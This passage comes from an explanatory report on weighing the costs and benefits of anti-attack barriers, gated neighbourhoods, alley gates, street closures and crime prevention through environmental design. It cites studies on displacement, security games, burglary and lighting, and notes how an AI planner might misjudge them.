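The share of risk removed, r, is almost as uncertain as p. An engineer can test whether a post stops a lorry, but r covers all the ways someone might attack the market. Expensive measures don't always have a high r. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres which estimated that encouraging people to report suspicious packages, the cheapest measure in the study, would reduce risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance would reduce it by only 15%.

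If an AI planner multiplies three such guesses, the resulting security score will look more precise than it is. It would be more honest to show the break-even probability next to a range for p, and to state which assumptions would change the recommendation if they were wrong. For Plan B at an ordinary market, several assumptions would have to be badly wrong at once for the recommendation to change.

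### Reasons to protect more than this

The calculation so far leaves out the harm that fear does in years without an attack. A year after the Magdeburg attack, a stallholder told Gregson (2025), in *Germany*, that fewer tourists were coming because people were frightened. The organisers' redesign of the market and the security measures were both partly meant to calm visitors.

If barriers reassure people, they do so every season, whether or not anyone attempts an attack, so the planner should not multiply that benefit by p. The market in the example draws 500,000 visits a year. If reassurance is worth €1 a visit, Plan B covers its €0.5 million cost without stopping any attack. If the barriers instead make each visit worth €1 less, the break-even probability doubles to 2%. Barriers could have either effect, and one visitor to the Magdeburg market compared it to Fort Knox. At a market with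 average risk, visitors' feelings about the barriers affect the result far more than the attacks the barriers might prevent, so planners have good reason to ask visitors and to check whether something cheaper would reassure them just as well.

Mueller and Stewart are reluctant to let fear justify much spending. They note that the Fort Hood shooting did not seem to cause widespread fear, and they argue that officials should be roughly risk-neutral, which means treating a 1% chance of 100 deaths as no worse than one certain death. Spending more to prevent the first risk because it is more frightening uses up money that could have saved more people elsewhere. This is a strong argument against treating fear as evidence of danger, but a weaker one against counting fear as a harm, because people who stay at home out of fear lose an evening out whether or not the fear is reasonable.

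The state also has a duty to protect life, and many people would say this duty still applies when the calculation counts against a protective measure. European human rights law supports a limited version of this view. In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life, but that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. In Tagayeva and Others v Russia (2017), it found that Russia had failed in this duty before the Beslan school siege of 2004, because the authorities had specific warning of an attack and did too little.

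The duty is therefore strongest when there is a specific warning, and the break-even method gives a similar result. Police in Trier closed the market in the morning, and The Straits Times' *German police detain Jordanian student over threat to Trier Christmas market* (2026) reports that they planned to let it reopen at around 6 p.m. If there was even a 1% chance of an attack that day, and an attack would have cost €100 million, closing the market avoided an expected loss of €1 million in exchange for some hours of lost trade. A 1% risk spread over a whole year only just justifies Plan B. Without a warning, a city has much more discretion over general precautions, and the duty to protect life does not require it to choose a wall over barriers.

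### Attackers who change their plans

The formula treats p as if it were the chance of a flood, so it ignores displacement to less protected targets.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the pattern of attacks shifted when a new policy began. Their statistical model related each kind of attack to the recent numbers of other kinds. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, from Enders's own university, the University of Alabama, describes the substitution as one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that fortifying US embassies had a similar effect, reducing attacks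 on the buildings but leading to more assassinations of officials and soldiers outside.

Metal detectors did work against hijacking. *Testing a rational choice model* found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once airports had detectors and police at checkpoints. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's evidence service, summarises an analysis of five studies that also found a clear drop in hijackings, but warns that four of the five used data from before 1989 and may not apply to airports today. Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, pushing attackers from hijacking to kidnapping could still save lives, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner.

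The same test applies to the square. Suppose an attacker who would choose the market, at a loss of €100 million, could instead attack a crowd elsewhere in the city, at a loss of €90 million. The barriers halve the expected loss at the market to €50 million, so he goes elsewhere. The city's expected loss falls by €10 million, although a planner looking only at the square would count €50 million. Plan B's break-even probability therefore rises from 1% to 5%. The wall costs twice as much as the barriers and prevents no further loss, because the barriers are already enough to send him elsewhere.

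German cities have many crowds outside Christmas markets, and the remaining seven incidents on the Reuters list took place in pedestrian and shopping streets, at a carnival parade, at a union demonstration and near a Pride celebration. The list does not prove that protecting markets moved the violence elsewhere. One driver was drunk, and officials suspected mental illness in several others, so some of these people may never have considered a market. Frank Hakelberg, head of an association of German fairground operators, told Knauth that security makes Christmas markets safer than an ordinary city centre. If he is right, an attacker who compares targets has a reason to prefer the city centre.

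### Software that plans for an opponent

Researchers who study security games build the attacker's response into the software. In the usual version, the defender decides how often to guard each target, and the attacker learns those odds and strikes where he expects to do the most damage. Suppose the city has one patrol, which always stops an attack where it is present, and two sites where an attack would cost €100 million and €50 million. If the patrol always guards the first site, the attacker picks the second and the city loses €50 million. If the patrol splits its time equally, he picks the first, and the expected loss is again €50 million. The best schedule assigns the patrol at random, with a two-thirds chance of guarding the first site and a one-third chance of guarding the second. Both sites then have an expected loss of about €33 million, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

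Los Angeles International Airport was an early user, and from 2007 it randomised its schedules for police checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California. Related systems later scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston. The Coast Guard system also dropped the assumption that an attacker always makes the best choice. Researchers then applied the approach in wildlife parks, where a system called PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers. Some of the newer work uses deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the layout planners in the previous section.

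When researchers moved from airports to wildlife parks, they gained data on attackers' behaviour, because poachers set snares often enough for software to learn from their past choices and for rangers to check its predictions. Attacks on crowds are far too rare for that, so the designers have to assume what the attacker wants and how much he knows. The city also can't randomise a wall or a line of barriers as it can a patrol, because these stay in place every day. An AI planner can still borrow the order of the calculation, which is to work out where an attacker would go after the city builds the plan, and only then add up the losses across the whole city.

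How much this matters depends on whether attackers choose targets as carefully as they do in the games. If Mueller is right that their choice is close to random, few will switch targets because of a barrier, but any one market is very unlikely to be attacked. If they choose carefully, a famous market is in more danger, but its barriers are more likely to send them elsewhere. Expensive barriers make the most sense against an attacker who is fixed on one place, or where an attack on any other target would kill far fewer people.

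### When protection costs lives

Protective measures can also kill people by changing how other people behave. After 9/11, the United States began to screen all checked baggage at airports. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) used five years of passenger data and found that this screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall, and by about 9% on flights from the 50 busiest airports.

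In 2005 the same economists had linked 9/11 to a rise in driving deaths, but Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that they could not tell whether fear or the hassle of security had caused people to drive. Baggage screening helped them separate the two because it started at different airports at different times. A general fear of flying would have affected all airports at once, so a drop in air travel that followed the start of screening at each airport points to the screening.

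Driving is much more dangerous than flying the same distance. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Mueller and Stewart, who cite an estimate from this research that the delays and costs of airport security cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. This estimate is less certain than the fall in passengers, since it also depends on how many of those passengers drove instead and how far. If it is roughly right, the new procedures would have had to prevent an attack on the scale of 9/11, which killed nearly 3,000 people, about every six years to offset the extra road deaths.

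An AI planner for the square should look for the same kind of effect. Plan C adds six minutes to each of 8,000 daily crossings, and some people will start driving instead. If that causes one extra road death every ten years, the yearly cost at €8 million per death is €0.8 million, nearly as much as the wall itself. The wall's break-even probability then rises from 1.7% to 3%, not counting the time people lose.

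## Gated and walled neighbourhoods

A gated neighbourhood is a residential area closed off by walls or fences, with controlled entry. Many cities have let residents create them, and *Is it safer behind the gates?*, by Breetzke, Landman and Cohn, cites an estimate of more than 26,000 in South Africa alone. The data on gated neighbourhoods are much better than the data on attacks on crowds, but they are mostly about burglary, and they conflict.

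### How a gate should keep burglars out

Branic and Kubrin (2018), in *Gated communities and crime in the United States*, draw on routine activities theory, which holds that a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and nobody is there to stop him. A wall leaves a burglar fewer ways in and out, so getting in takes more effort, and he must carry the goods past a point where someone might challenge him. Fewer outsiders have a reason to be on the street, so a stranger stands out. Some neighbourhoods also pay guards to check visitors and patrol.

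*Divided We Fall* (Blakely and Snyder, 1997) describes gates ranging from two-storey guardhouses staffed day and night to simple electronic arms that lift for anyone with the code. A car can get past one of these arms by following closely behind a resident's.

At Marblehead, a gated development in southern California, Blakely and Snyder found that the guards were lax and that their only job was to monitor traffic. Gang members got in from an adjacent park, and teenagers who lived inside caused some of the trouble.

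Cleaners, builders and delivery drivers also pass through the gate every day. Breetzke and colleagues report anecdotes of South African residents who gave burglars the entry code or stored stolen goods for them. They also suggest that residents who trust the outer wall may neglect their own locks, which would make burglary easy for anyone who gets past the wall. And burglars may take a gate as a sign that the people behind it own things worth stealing.

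### What the studies of gated neighbourhoods found

Addington and Rennison used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a representative sample of American households about crimes they experienced in the past six months. Unlike police records, the survey can capture burglaries that nobody reported. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance says in its summary of the study that burglars hit homes outside gated communities 33% more often than homes inside them. Branic and Kubrin describe the same study as finding 33% lower odds for gated homes. These statements aren't equivalent, because the first implies a rate about 25% lower inside gated communities. Either way, the difference is substantial, although burglary was rare in both groups.

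Branic and Kubrin studied Orange County, California. They used property listings to find gated homes and counted a census block as gated if it contained at least one, which gave them 844 gated blocks out of 13,564. Gated blocks had 42% less violent crime per resident than other blocks. The gap shrank to 29% once they accounted for residents' income, education, ethnicity and length of stay, and to 23% once they did the same for the surrounding half mile. Nearly half of the original gap therefore came from who lived in and around the gated blocks, and differences that the census does not record could explain some of the rest.

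Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Burglaries and entry controls in gated communities*, compared 698 gated communities in one large Chinese city with each other rather than with open areas. Those with stricter entry control had fewer burglaries, even after the researchers allowed for building age and height, house prices, management fees, rented homes and the number of migrants. This is useful evidence that it matters how well a gate works, but it is still a correlation. Estates that run strict gates may also be better at fixing locks and lights.

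Breetzke and colleagues found higher burglary rates in gated neighbourhoods in Tshwane, the South African municipality that includes Pretoria, although they had expected lower ones. They mapped 57,276 burglaries that police recorded from 2004 to 2006. They then compared 88 gated areas with two rings of land around them, and with circles around 88 random street junctions that had the same total area as the gated neighbourhoods. The table shows burglaries per square kilometre as a multiple of the city average.

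| Area | All burglaries | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside gated areas | 3.66 | 3.40 | 3.92 |
| Up to 150 metres outside | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| 150 to 300 metres outside | 3.16 | 3.35 | 2.97 |
| Around random junctions | 2.14 | 2.18 | 2.10 |

Breetzke and colleagues conclude that gating may attract burglars and that residents of gated areas are at greater risk than people elsewhere. Their figures don't establish this, because the burglary rates are per square kilometre, not per home. Gated areas had 25% more burglaries per square kilometre than the streets just outside, but if they also had 25% more homes in the same space, each home would face the same risk. The researchers wanted to count homes but could not get the data from private estates. They did find that the number of plots in a gated area was by far the strongest predictor of its burglaries, as one would expect if more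 homes simply mean more burglaries.

In Orange County, the average gated block had more property crimes a year than the average open block (2.40 against 1.53), but gated blocks had fewer per 100 residents (3.28 against 6.00). Gates look harmful by the first measure and helpful by the second, so an AI planner could penalise or reward them depending on which measure its designers used.

*Gated Communities and Their Consequences* (Levin, Ceccato and Lord, 2025) reviewed 202 studies, 19 of them on crime. About a third of those 19 found that gating reduced crime, 16% found that it increased crime, and just over half found no effect or no good evidence of one. These figures count a survey of a few estates the same as a study of a whole county, so they are a poor guide to the size of any effect. Levin and colleagues also note that the reductions were often short-lived. Donnelly and Kimble, for example,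 found a 24% fall in crime that did not last.

### Locking the alley behind the house

The evidence is stronger for alley gates, which are much smaller. Many older English terraces have a narrow alley along the back, which gives burglars a hidden way in and out. A gate closes the alley to everyone except residents, who have keys or a code, and leaves the street in front open.

*Gating Alleys to Reduce Crime* (Sidebottom, Tompson and colleagues, 2017) found "modest but significant" reductions in burglary in a meta-analysis. The College of Policing's *Alley gating* (2016), a summary of the same research for British police, reports that the team reviewed 43 studies and pooled the six with the strongest designs. Four of the six found a significant fall in burglary, and none found a rise. Burglary in the surrounding streets also fell slightly, though this could have been chance.

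Liverpool had one of the largest alley-gating schemes, with 3,178 gates around 106 blocks of housing. According to CrimeSolutions' *Alley Gating (Liverpool, England)*, burglary fell by 37% relative to comparison areas, and it fell further where the city gated more blocks. The researchers also checked whether burglary had moved into seven rings of land around the gated blocks. It fell in four rings, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Some burglars may therefore have moved a short distance, while others seem to have stopped targeting the whole area.

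The College of Policing says alley gates are likely to fail if burglars use the front door or live on the gated street, or if residents leave the gates open. High turnover among residents makes this worse, because more people hold keys and fewer of them care about the alley. The studies had too little data to test these explanations, but the explanations fit the problems at larger gated estates.

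The average alley gate cost £728, and only one of the five schemes with enough data to compare costs and benefits cost more than it saved. Few people other than residents need to walk behind a terrace, so the loss of everyday freedom is usually small. The decision is harder when the alley is a public right of way, and the college advises cities to check who uses and owns an alley before closing it.

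### Closing streets to cars in Los Angeles

In 1990 the Los Angeles Police Department began Operation Cul-de-Sac, closing 14 streets in the part of the city with the most drive-by shootings. Between 80% and 90% of the area's shootings and murders happened on streets that led directly to main roads, because gangs could drive in, shoot and leave quickly. Police blocked these streets with concrete dividers and later with iron gates, usually leaving one way in and out.

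Lasley (1998), in *"Designing Out" Gang Homicides and Street Assaults*, reports seven murders in the year before the closures and one in the following two years combined. Assaults fell from 190 to 163 and then to 138. Property crime dropped by 31% in the first year, but it fell almost as much in the comparison area and then returned to its old level in both. These figures suggest that the barriers reduced violence that relied on cars but did not stop thieves who lived nearby.

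Police chose the area because it had just had a terrible year. The next year would probably have been better anyway, but that can't easily explain the whole change. Even if the area normally had only three murders a year, the chance of one or none in two years would be less than 2%. This calculation assumes that murders happen independently, however, and gang murders often provoke more. Lasley's earlier and fuller evaluation also gives five murders for the first year instead of seven.

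*Using Traffic Barriers to "Design Out" Crime* (Lasley, 1996) reports that the barriers came with 15 additional officers on foot, bicycles and horses, along with clean-ups and tutoring. Most of this extra support ended during 1991 when the project lost its funding. The barriers stayed and assaults kept falling, so Lasley credits the barriers with that year's results. Violence rose again in 1992 after many of the barriers had broken, but murders also rose in the comparison area, and the city had major riots that year.

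Lasley found no sign that violence had moved to neighbouring areas. Murders also fell in the surrounding patrol areas. He thinks the barriers may have helped there too, but something else could have been reducing murders across the whole district. He suggests that gangs did not move because the neighbouring streets were controlled by rival gangs. Closures of single streets elsewhere in Los Angeles did worse, and people living nearby complained that the closures had sent both traffic and offenders to their streets.

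### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from selection. Wealthier people can more easily afford a gated home, and their wealth pays for better locks but also attracts thieves. In Tshwane, most gated areas are in the affluent suburbs that apartheid reserved for white residents, and burglars already favoured those suburbs, while the random junctions could be anywhere in the city. Comparing gated areas with these junctions therefore measures the combined effect of a rich suburb and a gate. The nearby rings are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is much smaller.

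Fear of crime also leads people to build gates. If residents close their streets after a series of burglaries, a later map will show gates where burglary is high, even if every gate has reduced it. Breetzke and colleagues had no figures from before the gates went up, so they could not tell whether the gates had raised burglary or been built in response to it. High burglary just outside the walls also does not show that the gates pushed crime there, since it may have been high before they were built.

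*Mobilising Civil Society Against Residential Burglary* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2017) ranks studies from 1 to 5 by how well they can identify a cause. The American household study and the Tshwane research are at level 1, the lowest, because each compares places at a single point in time. Studies of alley gating are at level 2 because researchers measured burglary before and after the gates were installed. The paper lists alley gating as a method that works, but leaves open whether gated communities do.

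The other main difference between these barriers is how well each one matched the crime, which an average across everything called a gate would hide. The alley gates closed the route burglars were using, and the Los Angeles barriers closed the route gunmen were using. A wall around an estate has to keep out everyone who does not belong there while admitting residents, their visitors and their staff. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some estates manage this much better than others. In Tshwane, the number of entrances made no difference once the researchers accounted for the size of the area and the number of plots, which weakens the case that having fewer entrances makes an area safer in itself.

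An AI planner with only the American figures would assume that every proposed gate would reduce crime. It would do better to find out how offenders currently enter, then look for before-and-after studies of barriers that closed that kind of route.

### What a gate costs, and who pays

The average gated area in Tshwane covers 0.35 square kilometres, equivalent to a square with sides of about 590 metres. Someone who used to walk straight through the middle of such a square would now have to go round, which doubles the distance to about 1,180 metres and adds roughly seven minutes. Zheng and colleagues' straight-line measure would not include this detour.

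Residents can usually drive through the gate without much delay, so living there mainly affects how much they walk and drive. Levin and colleagues report that people generally walk less in gated areas than in open ones, and that residents depend more on cars when there are few exits. Poorly connected pavements and a lack of nearby shops seem to explain more of this than the gate itself. Levin and colleagues also cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which opening gated communities made only a minor difference to traffic. A planner should therefore calculate the detours for each site, because a gate across a dead end may add almost nothing to anyone's journey.

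Some residents feel freer behind a gate, but others don't. In the same review, half the studies of fear found no clear effect, and 42% found that gating reduced it. Some residents felt safer at home while becoming more anxious about the world outside. In research by Paydar and colleagues, gates made women feel less safe, because fewer people were around to witness an assault, and some women avoided walking there. (Whether passers-by protect a street or bring burglars to it is a wider dispute about street design.)

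Gated estates can burden outsiders in ways that residents may never notice. At some estates, domestic workers and builders must use separate entrances and transport, while residents drive straight in. Street vendors can lose access to the places where they earn a living. Branic and Kubrin cite research by Le Goix and Vesselinov which found sharper social differences between gated areas and their surroundings than between other adjacent neighbourhoods. Levin and colleagues cite Álvarez-Rivadulla, who argues that gated areas segregate people about as much as ordinary suburbs do. Walls may therefore add less to segregation than they seem to, but they make it harder to reverse.

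Gates can also delay help. Branic and Kubrin cite Blakely and Snyder's earlier finding that gates may hinder the police. In Los Angeles, emergency crews needed a key. Some officers there complained that dealers sold drugs through the bars, then ran down the closed street while the patrol car drove several blocks to reach them.

The same closures gave some people more freedom. About a week after the barriers went up, around 200 more students a day were attending the local high school, and parents told Lasley they were less afraid of the walk to school. But critics complained of an "armed camp" and asked why the police put up barriers only in minority neighbourhoods. Before the closures, a police telephone survey found 94% approval, but residents later objected that they'd had little chance to take part in the planning.

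### Residents' reasons, and their neighbours' objections

People who live with frequent violence and weak policing have a strong case for a gate. Breetzke and colleagues cite surveys in which 71% of South Africans were afraid to walk alone in their own area after dark. People in that position may reasonably refuse to wait for the state to improve. Blakely and Snyder describe public housing projects and poor inner-city neighbourhoods that also used gates and guards, to keep out drug dealing and drive-by shootings. An open street may give these residents very little everyday freedom.

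Their neighbours can reply that private protection shifts the danger onto them. Suppose a gate prevents 40 burglaries a year inside, but 25 of them happen in the next street instead. The gate will look very successful to residents, but the city has prevented only 15 burglaries and the next street is worse off. Breetzke and colleagues cite an economic model by Helsley and Strange in which gating always diverts some crime elsewhere, even when it reduces the total.

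The measured evidence for displacement is weaker than this argument suggests. The alley-gating studies found little displacement, and burglary fell in most of the rings around Liverpool's gates. But those schemes left the streets open and covered whole blocks of ordinary housing. The complaints about single-street closures in Los Angeles show that displacement can happen, and no comparably good study has tested a rich estate surrounded by poorer homes. To find out whether a particular gate displaces burglary, a city could measure burglary on both sides before and after the gate closes, and make permission depend on the result.

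Money is a more persistent problem. Residents of gated communities pay for their own guards and street repairs as well as local taxes, and Blakely and Snyder report that some have asked for tax rebates. If enough of them succeed, the public police will have less money and people outside the gates will have less protection, even if the gates don't push burglars into other neighbourhoods.

Residents also close streets for reasons that have little to do with danger. Whitley Heights, a hillside neighbourhood in Hollywood, decided to install gates in 1986 although it had little crime. Its residents were at least as annoyed by commuters taking short cuts and people from the flats below parking on the hill as they were by crime. The flats' residents sued, and the California courts ruled that the gates must stay open. An AI planner that accepted "security" as the purpose of the gates would have wrongly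 counted easier parking as protection from attack.

### Which findings apply to deliberate attacks

The Los Angeles closures are the closest of these cases to attack prevention. The offenders wanted to kill people, their preferred method required a car, and the barriers stopped them using one. A strong enough barrier will also stop a lorry, however determined the driver is, so this part of the result should carry over to vehicle attacks, though barriers give no protection against someone who arrives on foot.

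The lack of displacement probably won't carry over to attackers who want to kill strangers for a cause. Gangs stayed on their own territory because entering a rival's was dangerous, but these attackers have no such territory and can travel to another crowd. Violence between hostile communities that live side by side, as in Belfast, may be tied to a place in the way gang violence was.

Entry control depends on recognising who belongs. A guard on a housing estate may know most residents by sight, but nearly everyone at a market is a stranger with a good reason to be there. An attacker can also get in by renting a flat, taking a job or booking a delivery. Levin and colleagues cite Atkinson and Smith, who found no significant difference in homicide rates between gated and open communities. Partners committed the most common killings inside the gates, and guards would have let them in.

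Walls also affect what happens once an attack has begun. Levin and colleagues say gated communities are vulnerable to *arrastões*, raids in which a group of thieves quickly robs many people at once. Having few exits makes it harder for victims to escape, and a locked gate can delay an ambulance, but burglary statistics don't measure either problem.

The percentages are the least transferable part of the evidence. Liverpool's 37% describes burglars who lost a hidden route to the back door and often decided the burglary was no longer worth the trouble. Someone who has spent months planning to kill people may be willing to go to much more trouble, so an AI planner that used 37% for r, the share of attack risk that a measure removes, could overestimate the protection.

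## Preventing crime by design without closing streets

Gates prevent crime by keeping people out, but planners can also try to make crime less likely in places that anyone can still walk through. Crime prevention through environmental design (CPTED) means shaping places so that crime is harder to commit or more likely to be seen. It includes gates, but much of it consists of windows, lamps, low fences and benches, which usually restrict people far less.

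### Jacobs, Jeffery and Newman

Jane Jacobs, an American writer on cities, argued in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that shopkeepers, residents at their windows and passers-by largely keep busy streets safe by watching them. She called this "eyes on the street" and wanted cities to mix homes with shops and let people walk through to encourage it. The criminologist C. Ray Jeffery, who named the field in 1971, wanted governments to rely less on punishing offenders and more on changing the surroundings in which people offend. In 1972 the architect Oscar Newman published *Defensible Space*, which drew on his work in New York's public housing. He thought residents protect a space they regard as their own, but stop when so many strangers pass through that nobody can tell who belongs there.

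British police sided with Newman. Their Secured by Design scheme, which has given awards to housing developments since 1989, advises that short cul-de-sacs without footpath links can be very safe. *In Defence of Walkability as a Crime Prevention Strategy* (Pina-Sánchez and Loader, 2026) argues that Newman and Jacobs were closer than their followers suggest. Both thought crime falls when people watch the street, and both disliked heavy traffic. Newman expected residents to do the watching, while Jacobs also counted on shopkeepers and strangers. She wrote about whole cities, and he wrote mostly about housing projects. According to *An Evidence Based Approach to Crime and Urban Design* (Hillier and Sahbaz, 2008), Newman even wrote that a constant flow of pedestrians and vehicles makes homes safer, and his *Defensible Space* contains no evidence for cul-de-sacs.

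### How each part should change behaviour

CPTED has several working parts, and each one depends on somebody acting differently:

- Natural surveillance puts a possible offender in view of ordinary people, through windows that face the street, low hedges and good lighting. He should expect a witness, and the witness should call the police or step in.
- Access control leads people through a few visible entrances. It can be as simple as a path that passes the front windows, so that a burglar has to approach where residents can see him.
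- Territorial cues, such as a low fence or a change of paving, mark where public space ends. Residents should feel entitled to ask what a stranger wants, and the stranger should feel that he needs an answer.
- Upkeep means mending lamps and clearing rubbish. It tells offenders that somebody looks after the place and would probably notice a crime.
- Activity support gives people a reason to be there, such as a playground or a café, so that they provide surveillance without meaning to.

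These parts can work against each other. A high fence marks territory clearly but hides a burglar who has climbed it, and a popular café brings in the strangers who worried Newman. They also depend on things a picture doesn't show. An image model can detect a window that overlooks the street, but not whether the person behind it would call the police.

Locks and other home security devices are some of the cheapest protection, and they affect nobody outside the home. Sherman and colleagues cite a study of 37,416 households in England and Wales in which homes with no security devices were seven times as likely to be burgled as homes with some. This is only a correlation, and people who fit locks may be more careful in other ways. But a city considering street changes to reduce burglary should probably look first at how secure its homes' doors and windows are.

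### Do passers-by bring burglars or deter them?

Permeability is how easily people can pass through a street network. Criminologists call Jacobs's view the encounter hypothesis, because more encounters mean more witnesses, and they call Newman's the enclosure hypothesis. Most research testing them is about burglary, and most of it supports Newman.

Johnson and Bowers (2010) compared burglary risk on individual street segments, the stretches between two junctions, on Merseyside in north-west England. Cul-de-sacs had the lowest risk, particularly winding ones, while major roads and the streets connected to them had a higher risk. Their statistical model accounted for the many conditions that neighbouring streets share, which earlier studies had ignored. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American publisher of police guides, describes similar results from Vancouver, where streets with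 more entrances had more crime. It adds that cul-de-sacs lose their advantage when they back onto woods or wasteland, which give burglars another way in.

The usual explanation is that burglars tend to choose houses they have noticed during their daily routines. Many people, including some burglars, pass houses on main roads on their way elsewhere. A burglar has little reason to enter a cul-de-sac unless he lives there or knows someone who does, and he is more likely to stand out there.

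Hillier and Sahbaz found a more complicated pattern in a London borough with about 102,000 homes. They used five years of police data on more than 13,000 burglaries and estimated movement on each street segment from its position in the street network. For houses, the odds of burglary rose by 18.7% with each step up in how easy the street was to reach from across the city, and by 10.2% with each step up in how much city-wide traffic was likely to pass through. But the odds fell by 15.3% with each step up in local through-movement, on routes within 300 metres. (Each measure has its own scale, so the percentages can't be compared with each other.) Houses seem to be at greater risk on streets that draw people from across the city, and safer on streets that neighbours use for short trips, such as going to the shops.

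The number of homes on a street also changes the result.

| Street segments | Burglaries per 100 homes in five years |
|---|---|
| Whole borough | 12.3 |
| One or two connections (roughly, cul-de-sacs) | 8.8 |
| One or two connections, fewer than 10 homes | 20.9 |
| Six connections, more than 100 homes | 8.6 |

Cul-de-sacs look safe on average, as Johnson and Bowers found, but small ones had more than twice the burglary rate of long, well-connected streets with many homes. Expensive houses on poorly connected streets had the highest rates. Seclusion may deter casual thieves from ordinary houses but hide a burglar who has targeted an expensive one. Good access from across the city was associated with more burglary on street segments with fewer than about 25 homes, and less burglary on segments with more homes. *Safety in Numbers* (Hillier and Sahbaz, 2012) also links more residents per segment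 to less burglary, as well as to less street robbery. The first study covers a single borough with few of the large cul-de-sac estates built later in the twentieth century, so the 25-home threshold is not a general rule.

### How both sides can be right

A burglar needs to know about a house, and he needs a few minutes in which nobody is watching. Extra footfall makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely. Suppose the number of burglars who notice a house is proportional to n, the number of people who pass it in an hour. Suppose also that a break-in takes three minutes and that any passer-by would put the burglar off. On average n ÷ 20 people pass in three minutes, so if they come at random, the chance that nobody does is e^(−n/20). The risk of burglary is then proportional to:

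n × e^(−n/20)

In an invented example, going from 5 passers-by an hour to 20 nearly doubles the risk of burglary, because the street attracts more burglars but is still often empty. Going from 20 to 60 reduces the risk to below its level at 5. If only one passer-by in four would put a burglar off, the risk peaks at 80 people an hour instead of 20. Researchers could therefore find Newman's pattern in a quiet suburb and Jacobs's on a busy city street. In *Street Network Structure and Crime Risk*, a computer simulation of burglars, residents and passers-by also supported both hypotheses.

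An AI planner that has learned only that connected streets have more burglary would recommend closing footpaths everywhere. Closures might reduce burglary on a street near the peak of the curve, but on a busy street they could increase it by removing witnesses.

Pina-Sánchez and Loader also object that researchers usually count crimes per street or per resident, even though many people on a shopping street live elsewhere. This objection applies mostly to crimes against people in the street. In Hillier and Sahbaz's data, streets with shops and other non-residential uses had 2.4 times as much robbery as purely residential ones. Pedestrian counts from five areas of London suggest that shopping streets have about four times as many people on foot, so the risk to each pedestrian would be about 40% lower there. Hillier and Sahbaz call this estimate provisional, and the pedestrian counts and robbery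 figures do not come from the same set of streets.

Pina-Sánchez and Loader found only one study, by Foster and colleagues, that compared walkable areas using both police records and residents' own reports of crime. Walkable areas had more crime in the police records but less according to residents. An AI planner should therefore score the risk to each person who uses the street.

### Stopping cars but not walkers

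A planner can also restrict cars without restricting pedestrians. In the Five Oaks neighbourhood of Dayton, Ohio, Newman divided the streets into groups of three to six, each with a single way in and out for cars. Pedestrians could still walk straight through. Pina-Sánchez and Loader report that crime fell by 26% and violent crime by 50%, while cut-through traffic fell by 67% and collisions by 40%. They give no figures for a comparison area, so part of the fall in crime may have had other causes. Ten of the 11 street-closure schemes in a 2002 review by Clarke blocked cars but let pedestrians through.

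London has since created many low traffic neighbourhoods, where planters and bollards stop drivers from cutting through residential streets. Pina-Sánchez and Loader cite research by Goodman and Aldred, who found a 10% fall in recorded crime in Waltham Forest. In neighbourhoods that introduced schemes during the Covid-19 pandemic, assaults and other violent crimes fell by four percentage points more than elsewhere. The second result is harder to interpret because the pandemic changed where people spent their time, but neither result suggests that keeping streets open to walkers made them more dangerous.

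These schemes also reduce injuries. A 2025 study by Furlong and colleagues found 37% fewer deaths and serious injuries from collisions inside the London schemes, relative to nearby areas. Pina-Sánchez and Loader argue that enclosed estates increase harm on roads elsewhere in the city because their residents drive more. In 2024, courts in England and Wales recorded 377 convictions for causing death by illegal driving, almost as many as the 389 for murder. Pina-Sánchez and Loader don't estimate how many of these offences result from the layout of housing estates. Still, a planner that counts burglaries inside an estate but ignores deaths on the roads outside could recommend a layout that does more harm than good.

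An AI planner should keep separate maps of the routes open to cars and the routes open to people on foot or in wheelchairs. A single permeability score would not distinguish the Dayton scheme from a wall that blocks everyone.

### Lighting New York's housing developments

The studies of street layout compare places that differ in many ways. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem by selecting at random which places to change. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports one such trial, run with New York's police and housing authority. The trial randomly assigned temporary light towers to half of 80 high-crime public housing developments for six months in 2016. It also randomised how many towers each of these developments received relative to its size.

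Serious outdoor crime at night was 12% lower in developments with light towers than in those without, but the standard error was 19%, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The main result comes from comparing developments that received many towers with those that received few. In that comparison, the average amount of added lighting reduced serious outdoor crime at night by 59% within the grounds. When the researchers included the two blocks around each development, in case crime had moved there, the reduction was 36%, which they treat as the minimum effect.

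A typical development had only three or four such crimes in six months, so a few incidents could change the estimate a lot. The researchers recalculated it leaving out each development in turn, and it barely changed. They also assigned each unlit development the amount of lighting its lit partner had received, and found no relationship between this hypothetical lighting and crime. The evidence that lighting reduces crime is therefore fairly good, but the exact percentage reduction is much less certain.

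The 36% reduction also applies only to serious crime committed outdoors at night. That was about 11% of serious crime in these developments, so the lights would reduce the total by about 4%. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that permanent lighting would cost $200,000 a year per development and prevent crime worth $770,000, if the effect lasts beyond six months. Sherman and colleagues think extra street lighting is unlikely to reduce burglary, which is compatible with the New York result because most of the outdoor night-time crime there was assault and robbery.

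In the journal version of the study, Chalfin and colleagues report that arrests also fell sharply. The lights probably discouraged people from offending, because arrests should have risen at first if the lights had worked by helping police catch offenders. The lights may also have given residents more freedom. In a city survey, only 21% of public housing residents felt safe walking around their neighbourhood at night, compared with 50% by day. The trial did not measure whether more residents went out.

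### Greening Philadelphia's vacant lots

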